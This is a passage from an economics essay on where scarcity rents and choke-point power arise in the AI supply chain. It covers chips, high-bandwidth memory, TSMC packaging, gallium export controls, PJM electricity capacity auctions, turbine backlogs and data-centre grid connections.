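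Suppose *M* = 100, β = γ, and people initially spend 20 on the automated good. The rent is then 80, which people can pay because the owners of the fixed good spend their rent too. Suppose automation then cuts the unit price by 90 percent. If people buy two and a half times as much, spending on the automated good falls to 5 and the rent rises to 95. If they buy 20 times as much, spending rises to 40 and the rent falls to 60. If they buy exactly ten times as much, spending and rent don't change.

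The same price cut can therefore raise the rent, lower it or leave it unchanged. The outcome depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more of the automated good. If they lose interest quickly, they buy only a little more and spend the money they save on things that are still scarce.

When software becomes cheaper to build, spending on it can rise or fall. The Bun rewrite was new spending, because the team would not have attempted it without agents. A firm that builds a tool instead of buying one may spend less. We can't tell from US software investment figures which effect is larger, because the shares of packaged, in-house and custom software can shift without changing the total.

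Song's result seems to conflict with the table, where the scarce input gained even when software replaced it easily. But software in the table is free and adds to output, while in Song's economy it draws on a limited pool of resources. The fixed good also plays a different role, since well-placed land competes with software for people's money, whereas chips help run it. If people spend much more on software, land could lose rent while chips gain it.

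Song's formula also assumes that competition pushes the price of the automated good down to its cost. Suppose the cost of making the software falls from 20 to 5, but the seller keeps charging 20 because customers would find it hard to leave. The seller keeps the other 15 as profit. If its owners spend that profit as other people would, the rent on the fixed good rises from 80 to 95, because making the software now uses only 5 in resources. Anyone who put customers' spending into the formula would still enter 20 and wrongly conclude that the rent had stayed at 80. Song acknowledges that a version for markets like this has to separate production costs, profits and rents.

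Software also departs from the model because one person's use of a finished program doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. Song's automated good is cheap to reproduce, but each unit serves only one user. That describes an answer from an AI model, which occupies a chip while it is generated, but not the code of the prescription app, which costs almost nothing to copy. Most of the cost of that code comes before the first sale, so a price equal to the cost of one more copy would never repay the developers. They need some protection from competition, such as copyright or customers who are reluctant to switch. Agents make imitation cheaper, which weakens one source of protection and leaves the seller more dependent on the others, which is Teece's argument again.

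### When computing power keeps its rent

Song shows that whether chips gain from cheap software depends on what the chips limit. Their supply is slow to expand and every program needs them, but those two facts don't guarantee a gain.

The first case is an economy where chips are one ingredient among several. Output is *X* = *AK*^η*G*^(1 − η), where *K* is a fixed stock of chips, *G* is the amount of the general resource that producers use, *A* is productivity and η, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of chips. If people want only a fixed quantity *X*, producers need less of the general resource as *A* rises. Under competition, chip owners earn η/(1 − η) times what producers spend on the general resource, so their income shrinks too. With Song's value of 0.35 for η, each tenfold rise in productivity divides the chip owners' rent by about 35. Every chip is still running, but an extra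 one would save producers almost nothing, so they will pay almost nothing for it.

In the other case, the chips cap how much producers can deliver, however much they spend on anything else. If people want more than the cap allows, the price rises until some of them stop buying. The gap between that price and the cost of production goes to the chip owners, and cheaper production can widen it. In Song's simulations, the chip owners' rent rises from about 446 to 607 under a binding cap, while under the fixed stock it falls from 64 to almost zero. The simulated economy is invented, so only the direction of these changes matters, not their size.

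Suppose that a data centre can answer a million patients' questions an hour and that patients want to ask two million. Making the prescription app cheaper to build does not increase that capacity, and it may lead more people to ask. The data centre's owner can charge a high price for as long as the shortage lasts. If engineers then find a smaller model that answers two million questions an hour on the same chips, the scarcity rent disappears. A limited number of chips is therefore weak evidence of a lasting rent. Better evidence would be customers who are willing to pay the current price and still have to wait.

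*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) predicts that nearly all income will eventually go to computing power. It models artificial general intelligence, defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computers. Once AI can do every task that growth depends on, output grows in step with computing power, while wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero.

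The main difference from Song's first case is that Song holds the quantity of the automated good fixed, while people in Restrepo's economy always have a use for more output. Chip owners' income grows in Restrepo's model because they have more chips. The price of a unit of computing settles at a constant level, so they collect no growing premium for scarcity. Because Restrepo assumes competitive markets, no owner in the model can gain by refusing to sell. Computing power would therefore become the main source of income without becoming a choke point.

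### Price and denial

Everything so far concerns what the holder of an input can charge. Song notes that owning an input may also bring influence when the rent is zero, for example because the owner can exclude others.

For a small change in price, the effect on the buyer is

percentage change in product cost = cost share × percentage change in input price.

If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price adds 0.001 percent to that cost. Using less of the input after such a small price change would save the buyer a negligible amount, because the buyer was already using the cheapest mix of inputs. Even if the input's price doubles, the product's cost rises by at most 0.1 percent.

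Withholding the same input can be far more damaging. The next table applies the same production function to an input with a cost share of 0.1 percent. It shows how much output remains when the supply of that input falls and everything else stays the same.

| Supply of the input that remains | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 99.8% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |

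The cost share is the same in every cell, so the buyer can learn almost nothing from it about the danger of losing the input. With an elasticity of 2, losing the input entirely barely affects the buyer. With an elasticity below one, production stops without the input, although at 0.5 a buyer can get by on surprisingly little of it. That makes smuggling and stockpiles valuable, since even a small supply can keep a factory running.

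In a working paper with the same title as his talk, Jones also argues that the gains from AI may arrive slowly even if the harm from an attack or a cut-off comes at once. Improving one link in a chain does little while the other links stay weak, but breaking one can do great damage.

The output figures in the table apply to a sudden cut-off. The damage would shrink over time, because elasticities usually rise as engineers redesign the product and new suppliers appear.

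A seller who can credibly refuse to supply an essential input can also raise its price by more than 1 percent. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost, its price rises a hundredfold, and buyers cannot use less of it, the product's cost goes up by about 10 percent. Many buyers would pay that to avoid shutting down. A low price may mean that several sellers compete, or that a single seller has never tried to use its position.

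A government that wants concessions may prefer to withhold an input rather than charge a high price for it. If the input is cheap, as gallium is, the country supplying it loses little revenue by refusing to sell, while buyers may be unable to make an entire product.

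## Chips, memory and cloud capacity

Supplying chips can give companies the power to charge high prices and to refuse customers. One company doesn't necessarily have both powers, because no company makes an AI chip alone. Even Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, owns no chip factory.

### How an AI chip is made

Accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, do a huge number of simple calculations at once. Designers at Nvidia and rivals such as AMD and Google describe the circuits in code. Specialised programs turn that code into a layout of billions of transistors and check it for errors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of these programs.

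The layout goes to a factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan. Machines build the circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. They add a thin layer of material, print a pattern on it, etch part of it away and repeat the process for the next layer. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines that print with it. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, the ones that do the calculating, at 92 percent.

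An accelerator also needs memory that supplies data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the logic chip. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make all of it. A packaging plant then joins the stack and the logic chip into one unit, and TSMC does about 90 percent of this work.

Nvidia sells about 86 percent of the finished accelerators. Many go to cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63 percent of the cloud market between them.

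The AI supply chain includes much more than chips, memory and cloud capacity. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 137 elements, including helium and networking hardware. Liu and Turobov found that a third of these elements don't appear in any of the 117 policy documents they reviewed.

### What the concentration index measures

Akimitsu measures concentration in these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. In high-bandwidth memory, three firms hold 57, 22 and 21 percent of the market, so the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The last column shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result.

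| Market | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design programs | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

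Some sources group small suppliers together, and Akimitsu leaves the square of their combined share out of the sum. The index is therefore a minimum, though the omission rarely matters. For example, if one firm did all the packaging that TSMC doesn't, its share would add only 100 points. Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, but Nvidia's share alone would contribute about 7,400.

The rows are not fully comparable. The packaging figure counts firms, while the gallium figure counts countries and treats every Chinese refinery as one supplier. Counting by country suits gallium because one government licenses its exports, but governments don't always control the factories in their territory. Liu and Turobov make this point about company headquarters too. The cloud figure measures revenue rather than installed chips, so if a cloud company keeps its best chips for its own models, the figure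 leaves them out.

Akimitsu argues that a high index indicates a real bottleneck in these markets because each is a narrow step with few substitutes. But the argument assumes that substitutes are few, which is what it needs to show, and a high index isn't enough to establish that. Cobalt refining scores 6,241 on the same index, well above high-bandwidth memory, even though battery makers have been switching to designs without cobalt.

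A sole supplier may also face a powerful customer. According to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei plans to wait until 2030 to use ASML's newest kind of EUV machine, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. ASML can't make TSMC buy the new machine while the old kind is good enough. If ASML stopped selling both kinds, TSMC couldn't equip another advanced factory, but ASML's score would be the same.

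### Which advantages agents can copy

Cheap software should increase demand for chips, both while agents write the code and whenever a finished program calls a model. 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, reports that SK hynix listed software development first among the fields where growing use of AI was driving investment in data centres. SK hynix sells memory, so it benefits when people expect a boom, and it didn't separate coding from the other uses it named, such as customer service and search.

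TSMC's order book is better evidence of a shortage, whatever is causing it. Wei said in October that demand still far exceeded supply and customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). He couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. Customers willing to pay the current price still have to wait, so chips now seem to limit output in a way that lets their suppliers collect a scarcity rent.

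Some of the industry's advantages are software, and agents could erode those. Nvidia introduced its CUDA programming tools in 2007, and AI developers have built on them ever since. To move a program to a rival's chip, programmers may have to rewrite its kernels, the short routines that do the heavy calculation, and tune them until they run fast. This work resembles the Bun rewrite. An agent can try many versions of a kernel, compare their output with the old kernel's, time them, and keep the fastest one that gives the right answers.

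Speed matters much more here than it did for Bun, because a buyer whose kernels give the right answers at half the speed would need twice as many chips. Agents should make the most difference to medium-sized customers, since the largest could afford to switch chips long before agents existed. Suppose a rival's chips would save a buyer 10 percent, and agents cut the cost of switching from $50 million to $5 million. A company that spends $10 billion a year on accelerators would save $1 billion a year, so it would switch at either cost. A company that spends $100 million a year would save $10 million, so it would recover the cost within a year only if switching cost $5 million.

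So far Nvidia's accounts show no sign that these customers are leaving. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to everyone else, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else, which include some very large buyers, had nearly tripled in a year. Nvidia also reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent over the same year.

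The shortage may be hiding some of the effect. A customer that moves its code to another company's chip still has to get the chip, and Wei says almost every AI company works with TSMC. While TSMC's factories are full, rivals can't take many of Nvidia's customers, even if the code is easy to move. If agents have made it easy to switch, Nvidia should have to cut its prices once rivals have chips to spare.

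Even if Nvidia lost many customers, most of the supply chain would stay the same, because the main rival accelerators also use TSMC's factories and high-bandwidth memory. Buyers would no longer pay Nvidia's prices, but they would still pay for what its suppliers charge. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Developers go there partly because so many others do, and an agent can't reproduce that by translating code.

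The programs that lay out chips are probably less exposed than they look, because a layout mistake may come to light only after the factory has made the chips, which can take months and cost millions of dollars. Designers want programs that have already worked on the factory's own process, and a newcomer would have to earn that trust even if its code cost little to write. Agents can probably help sooner with design work, such as drafting circuit descriptions and tests for them. If that lets more companies design chips, each will need design programs and a place in TSMC's queue, so AI-assisted design could strengthen both TSMC and the companies that sell those programs. If a leading-edge chip laid out with AI-written programs worked when it came back from the factory, that would be good evidence against this view.

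### Where the money goes

The table shows operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. The figures cover the third quarter of 2026, except Nvidia's, which cover the three months to late October.

| Company | Main product | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Memory | 80% |
| Nvidia | Accelerators | 67% |
| TSMC | Fabrication and packaging | 59% |
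| Anthropic | Access to AI models | −3% |

The margins in the table don't follow the concentration index. SK hynix has the highest, at 80 percent, even though high-bandwidth memory is much less concentrated than packaging. That margin covers everything the company sells, including ordinary server memory and storage. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that the company's revenue more than quadrupled in a year. No company can quadruple its factories that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive products. Having few competitors probably helps SK hynix in a shortage, but it had the same two main rivals in 2023, when demand was weak and it made an operating loss.

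Income can also move between parts of the supply chain. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, a three-point drop would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion. Higher memory prices could explain the drop, in which case memory makers would be taking some of the income Nvidia used to keep.

TSMC's margin is high for a manufacturer, though lower than one might expect for a company with 90 percent of a market. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a recent dip in its gross margin to larger shipments from its new 2-nanometre process. TSMC's power may be clearer in the terms it sets. It is still discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip-making project started by Tesla and SpaceX, and C.C. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run the factory. He can demand this of a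 would-be competitor because few others could offer the same expertise. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain see TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

Buyers have responded by reserving supplies years ahead. SK hynix has promised more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 customers, including large cloud companies. Nvidia raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. A newcomer that wants memory in 2027 has to compete for the remaining capacity.

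Anthropic's accounts show that buying computing power late is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

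The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term computing, not the extra that Anthropic paid for buying it late. If the same capacity would have cost $4.4 billion under long contracts, the premium of about 13 percent would account for the entire loss. But the donation charge was more than three times the loss, so Anthropic would also have made a profit without it. The adjusted operating margin is a better guide than the loss because it leaves out donations and stock-based pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because of short-term computing. That four-point drop equals roughly $680 million on the quarter's revenue.

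Anthropic paid this premium in the least concentrated market in Akimitsu's table, which fits the distinction between a bottleneck and a choke point. When capacity is short, competing sellers can all charge more, but no single seller could have shut Anthropic out.

To escape these prices, Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. This reduces its risk of overpaying next quarter, but it may end up owing money on data centres it doesn't need. The two people with the prescription app can't make commitments like these, so they pay whatever their model provider charges. The provider's own computing costs affect how low that price can go.

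### When new factories open

High prices encourage suppliers to build more capacity, and both TSMC and SK hynix are doing so. The companies set their own schedules and may miss them.

| Expansion | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SK hynix's M15X memory plant reaches full capacity | End of 2026 |
| SK hynix's first factory at Yongin begins operating | 2027 |
| TSMC doubles annual output from its 2-nanometre process | 2027 |
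| TSMC's second Arizona factory begins volume production | Third quarter of 2027 |
| An additional TSMC 3-nanometre factory opens in Tainan | First half of 2028 |

TSMC plans to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and to build 13 more factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years. It has already moved up its Arizona schedule. Coding agents can't speed up this work much, because people still have to pour concrete and install ASML's machines. A factory that TSMC announced in October 2026 will not produce chips in volume until 2028.

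SK hynix nevertheless expects memory to remain short through 2030, because each generation is harder to make and new plants take long to build. The company is negotiating five-year contracts, so it benefits if customers believe this forecast. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*, reports that SK hynix's long-term contracts let prices follow the market only within an agreed range. If the range has a high enough floor, SK hynix's income could stay high after the shortage ends, because customers who signed during it would still be paying elevated prices.

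Demand may also keep growing faster than supply. Nvidia has raised its forecast of revenue growth for the financial year ending in January 2028 from 70 to 75 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). In the default settings of a teaching calculator from Stanford, demand for computing grows by 310 percent a year, while chip production grows by 45 percent, memory bandwidth by 28 percent and energy capacity by 15 percent. The calculator is based on the assumption that the slowest-growing input limits the whole system and that its supplier can charge the most.

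The calculator helps explain why profits might move from chips to memory or energy, but its rule is too simple. Growth rates don't show which input is short today, because an input with plenty of spare capacity can grow slowly without causing a shortage. Demand also can't stay so far ahead of supply for long, because prices will rise, engineers will find ways to use fewer chips, or customers will go without.

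Shortages also end when buyers stop spending. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI investment doubles from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. They find that the largest infrastructure suppliers have real revenue and high margins to support their share prices, but that investment in some parts of the industry has grown faster than the income it was meant to produce. If the income doesn't follow, orders for chips will fall while the new factories are opening, and SK hynix, which lost money in the last downturn, could lose money again.

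Such a glut would hurt TSMC's profits more than its power to refuse customers. Even if half of TSMC's machines stood idle, a customer with a finished design would still have few other places to get the chip packaged.

### Gallium

Gallium costs chipmakers so little that the power to refuse to supply it is much easier to separate from the power to charge for it. Nobody mines gallium on its own. Bauxite contains traces of it, which plants can recover with extra equipment when they refine bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. By 2025 China made about 900 tonnes a year, almost all of the world's primary supply.

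China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States in response to American controls on advanced chips. Akimitsu reports that the price outside China rose sharply. In November 2025 China suspended the ban for a year, and it has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

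Trade hardly followed these legal changes. Chinese export data show no gallium metal going to the United States after June 2023, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). Shipments had stopped about 18 months before the ban, and they didn't resume when China suspended it. The licensing system alone may have been enough to stop the trade, since officials can block an application by leaving it unanswered.

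Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that China had finally approved a shipment around the time Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Two of them said the shipment was less than one tonne. That is a tiny fraction of Chinese output, so it will do little for American supply. It looks more like a concession in the negotiations, and the two-month extension of the suspension means China can soon threaten to withdraw it.

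The restrictions have not visibly held back AI chips. TSMC and Nvidia kept growing throughout, although the ban on exports to America was a poor test for TSMC because most of its factories are in Taiwan. Chinese gallium exports to other countries also became erratic, falling from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to three kilograms in April 2026. American buyers turned to Canada and Japan, which mostly supply recycled gallium. Buyers seem to have managed with stocks, scrap and small deliveries, but we can't infer from this how long they could manage with no deliveries.

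The gallium choke point is also unusually easy to bypass. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. One study that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Since 2023, companies have announced gallium recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

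These projects may fail for the same reason as the earlier German and Hungarian ones. China can lower its price until its new competitors close, and investors who expect this won't pay for the equipment. Akimitsu suggests that governments could guarantee a minimum price or promise to buy the output. Chipmakers spend so little on gallium that they could easily afford to contribute.

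## Electricity and the right to connect to the grid

New chip factories will relieve the shortage of computing power only if data centres can get the electricity to run the chips. International Business Times' *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Data centres could account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity demand. Cheap software adds to this growth because every program that calls a model uses some power.

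Developers in the United States can build a data centre faster than anyone can build the power plants and lines to supply it, even though the country isn't running out of energy. A developer needs four things from different people, and whether the delay gives any of them control depends on which thing is missing.

| What the developer needs | Who can refuse it | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
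| Energy | Owners of power plants | Keep a plant out of the market |
| Generating equipment | Turbine makers | Sell the production slot to someone else |
| A grid connection | Utilities and grid operators, under regulators' rules | Decline the request or leave it waiting |
| Local permission | Cities, counties and states | Reject the site or pause all applications |

### What a year's delay costs

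A site that draws 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours if it runs all year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $526 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer spends $40 billion on buildings and chips and expects to earn $10 billion a year by renting out the computing power. Electricity would then cost about 5 percent of revenue. If the chips arrive before the power does, the developer has $40 billion tied up in buildings and chips that earn nothing. At a 10 percent cost of capital, a one-year delay costs $4 billion, and the chips age while they sit idle.

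*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a detailed financial model and reaches a similar result. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. At the same rate, a 1,000-megawatt site would lose more than $5 billion, enough to buy nearly ten years of its electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Its developer could pay an extra $570 per megawatt-hour throughout the first year and lose no more than by waiting.

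They also find that doubling the price of electricity would cost less than a year's delay. That is plausible, because an extra $526 million a year for electricity over 15 years has a present value of about $4 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. But the comparison depends on what computing power earns. A year's delay is expensive when customers are waiting for chips, but the developer might welcome it during a glut.

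### Energy and the capacity auctions

The best evidence of a shortage comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. PJM (2026) announced in July that its auction for the year beginning in June 2028 had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. The auction brought in only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to old ones. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent, so the shortfall raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't make them certain.

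The price in PJM's capacity auction for 2028/29 reached the cap of $325 per megawatt-day that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had approved. Without the cap it would have been $555, according to Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction*. At that price, the same capacity from the same plants would have earned their owners about $11.6 billion more for the year. Most of these plants already exist, so much of the higher payment is scarcity rent, and regulators have decided how much of it the owners can keep.

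Even the uncapped price would hardly deter a data centre, because capacity costs little compared with a year's delay. Excluding the extra it owes for reserves, a 1-gigawatt site would pay about $119 million a year at the capped price of $325 per megawatt-day and $203 million at the uncapped price of $555. Households pay the higher price too, though they did little to cause it. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres.

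Plant owners have less power to refuse a sale than their income suggests. PJM checks whether it could meet demand without a given seller and the two largest others. In a shortage it usually could not, so it limits the price that the seller can ask for an existing plant. It applied such limits in the July auction. An owner would also find it difficult to withhold a plant's electricity from data centres in particular, because it goes into a shared grid.

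Part of the shortage may not last. PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, so a data centre that exists only in a forecast can raise the price. PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to fill the gap, but by November 2026, after utilities had lowered their forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630 (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). Later that month the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

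Owners of new power plants could keep a high income for longer. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes contracts of up to 15 years in the emergency purchase, at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day. PJM wants the areas where large users are driving up demand to pay for it. FERC suspended the original plan for five months to settle disputed details, so PJM now hopes to begin in March 2027. If PJM signs the contracts and the data centres don't come, somebody will still have to pay for the plants.

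### Turbines

A developer who can't get enough power from the grid can build a gas plant, but must first buy a turbine. Jaffe (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract and was scheduling deliveries for 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of large turbines on order. Treating these backlogs as shares of a three-firm market gives a concentration index of about 4,000, close to that of high-bandwidth memory. The comparison is rough, because GE Vernova counts reservations as well as firm orders and other companies make smaller turbines.

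In one quarter, GE Vernova signed contracts for 20 gigawatts of turbines and shipped three gigawatts. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, planned to raise production to 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which the company would need almost six years to work through its backlog. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that he did not yet see a reason to expand further. His caution is understandable, because a turbine factory can outlast the boom in demand that justified building it, but it also helps keep turbines expensive.

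The manufacturers are profiting from this. GE Vernova (2026) reported that orders across all its businesses rose 71 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and that its profit margins widened. Siemens Energy plans to speed up a €6 billion share buyback, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s*, so some of the money is going to shareholders while customers wait for turbines.

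Turbine makers nearly hold a choke point, but they seem to sell to anyone who will pay and wait. A customer turned away by GE Vernova could go to Siemens Energy, though S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy was itself "booked out" to 2028. Switching might therefore delay a project by years. That would still hurt less than losing TSMC's packaging, since electricity can also come from solar panels, batteries, old power plants or smaller engines.

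### Who controls the connection

Power plants and data centres connect through different processes, and the typical five-year wait that Akimitsu reports applies to power plants. PJM has reformed its queue for power plants, and in August 2026 it accepted 715 projects, totalling 201.5 gigawatts, for studies that should take one to two years. According to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, projects totalling 51 gigawatts already have signed connection agreements. Many of these are not going ahead or are delayed by such things as state permits and supply chain backlogs, and a plant that can't get a turbine gains little from the right to connect.

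Cheap software could shorten grid connection studies, because they consist mostly of analysis. PJM is already working with Tapestry, a Google project, to speed them up with AI. AI agents can do less to speed up the construction that follows.

PJM has no connection queue for data centres. Developers apply to their local utility, which tells PJM how much new demand to expect. Twelve utilities presented forecasts in September 2026, according to *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026).

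At a given site, the utility comes closest to passing all four tests. It usually owns the only wires, a developer can't quickly build a second set, and the utility does much of the work that determines when service begins. But it can't choose its customers as freely as Nvidia can, because regulators approve its rates and can penalise unfair treatment. It also has a reason to connect large customers, since they bring in revenue.

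The grid operator's authority is even narrower. In August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve special terms for new users of 50 megawatts or more. Under the plan, these users could connect without bringing enough new generating capacity to cover their demand, but in an emergency PJM could make them reduce the uncovered part before it used its existing emergency programmes. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM is at the centre of the network but lacks the legal authority to use that position fully, like the United States in Farrell and Newman's account of internet communications.

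No single national rule governs how very large users connect. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to write one for users of 20 megawatts or more. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. Its orders cover five subjects:

- faster studies of requests for service
- who pays for new lines, and how openly operators report the cost
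- data centres that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for users who can reduce their demand
- joint studies of large users and the power plants near them

In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggests defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. White & Case adds that the definition covers connections to lines above 69 kilovolts. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* says the orders did not change any operator's terms of service and that FERC wanted to protect existing deals. Companies that already have connection agreements may therefore keep an advantage over later applicants.

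The operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants in a single one-year review, as Howland reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). If FERC approves the proposal and PJM keeps to the schedule, the studies will be faster, but developers will still need somebody to build the lines.

### Local permission

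Local governments can refuse a data centre even when there is enough power for it. They usually control land use, so they can reject a proposal or adopt a moratorium, which temporarily halts applications or construction. A one-year moratorium would cost a 1-gigawatt project with no other site more than $5 billion, about as much as a year's wait for a grid connection.

*The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a survey by the news site Heatmap in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities. Activists have organised more than 130 protests. The survey doesn't show how many projects officials will reject, though, and a county that needs the tax revenue may approve a data centre that most residents oppose.

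Local officials are too scattered to act as a single holder of a choke point, but they can cause a shortage without coordinating. If enough counties refuse projects for the same reasons, developers will run out of good sites. No single county could lift this national bottleneck, so a developer would have nobody to bargain with. A state legislature could turn the bottleneck into something closer to a choke point by taking the decision away from the counties.

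### Ways around the grid

Many developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* reports that large users have preferred to locate beside power plants because connections in PJM take so long. Energy Connects reports growing use of Siemens Energy's gas turbines where new grid connections are delayed. The company took orders for 179 turbines in half a year, nearly as many as the 194 it sold in the previous year.

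On-site gas can make sense even when it is expensive. Strazik accepted an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt as a fair illustration of the market for US turbine orders in 2025. At that price, 1 gigawatt costs $2.5 billion. If the plant let a data centre open a year early, the developer could abandon it when the grid connection arrived and still profit, before fuel and backup costs. However, a large turbine ordered now may not arrive before the connection does. Strazik concedes that the rush gives smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines an advantage in the short term, but he expects buyers to favour large ones in the 2030s because they are more economical.

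Flexible demand may be a cheaper way to get around the grid bottleneck. Grid operators plan for the few hours when demand is highest or plants fail, so a data centre that can cut its use in those hours needs much less new capacity. A site with the illustrative revenue of $10 billion a year would lose about $57 million if it shut down completely for 50 hours a year. Batteries could cover some of those hours, and storage makes up 314 of the 715 projects in PJM's queue. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, already has FERC approval for a service that lets large users connect for up to seven years if the operator can interrupt their supply.

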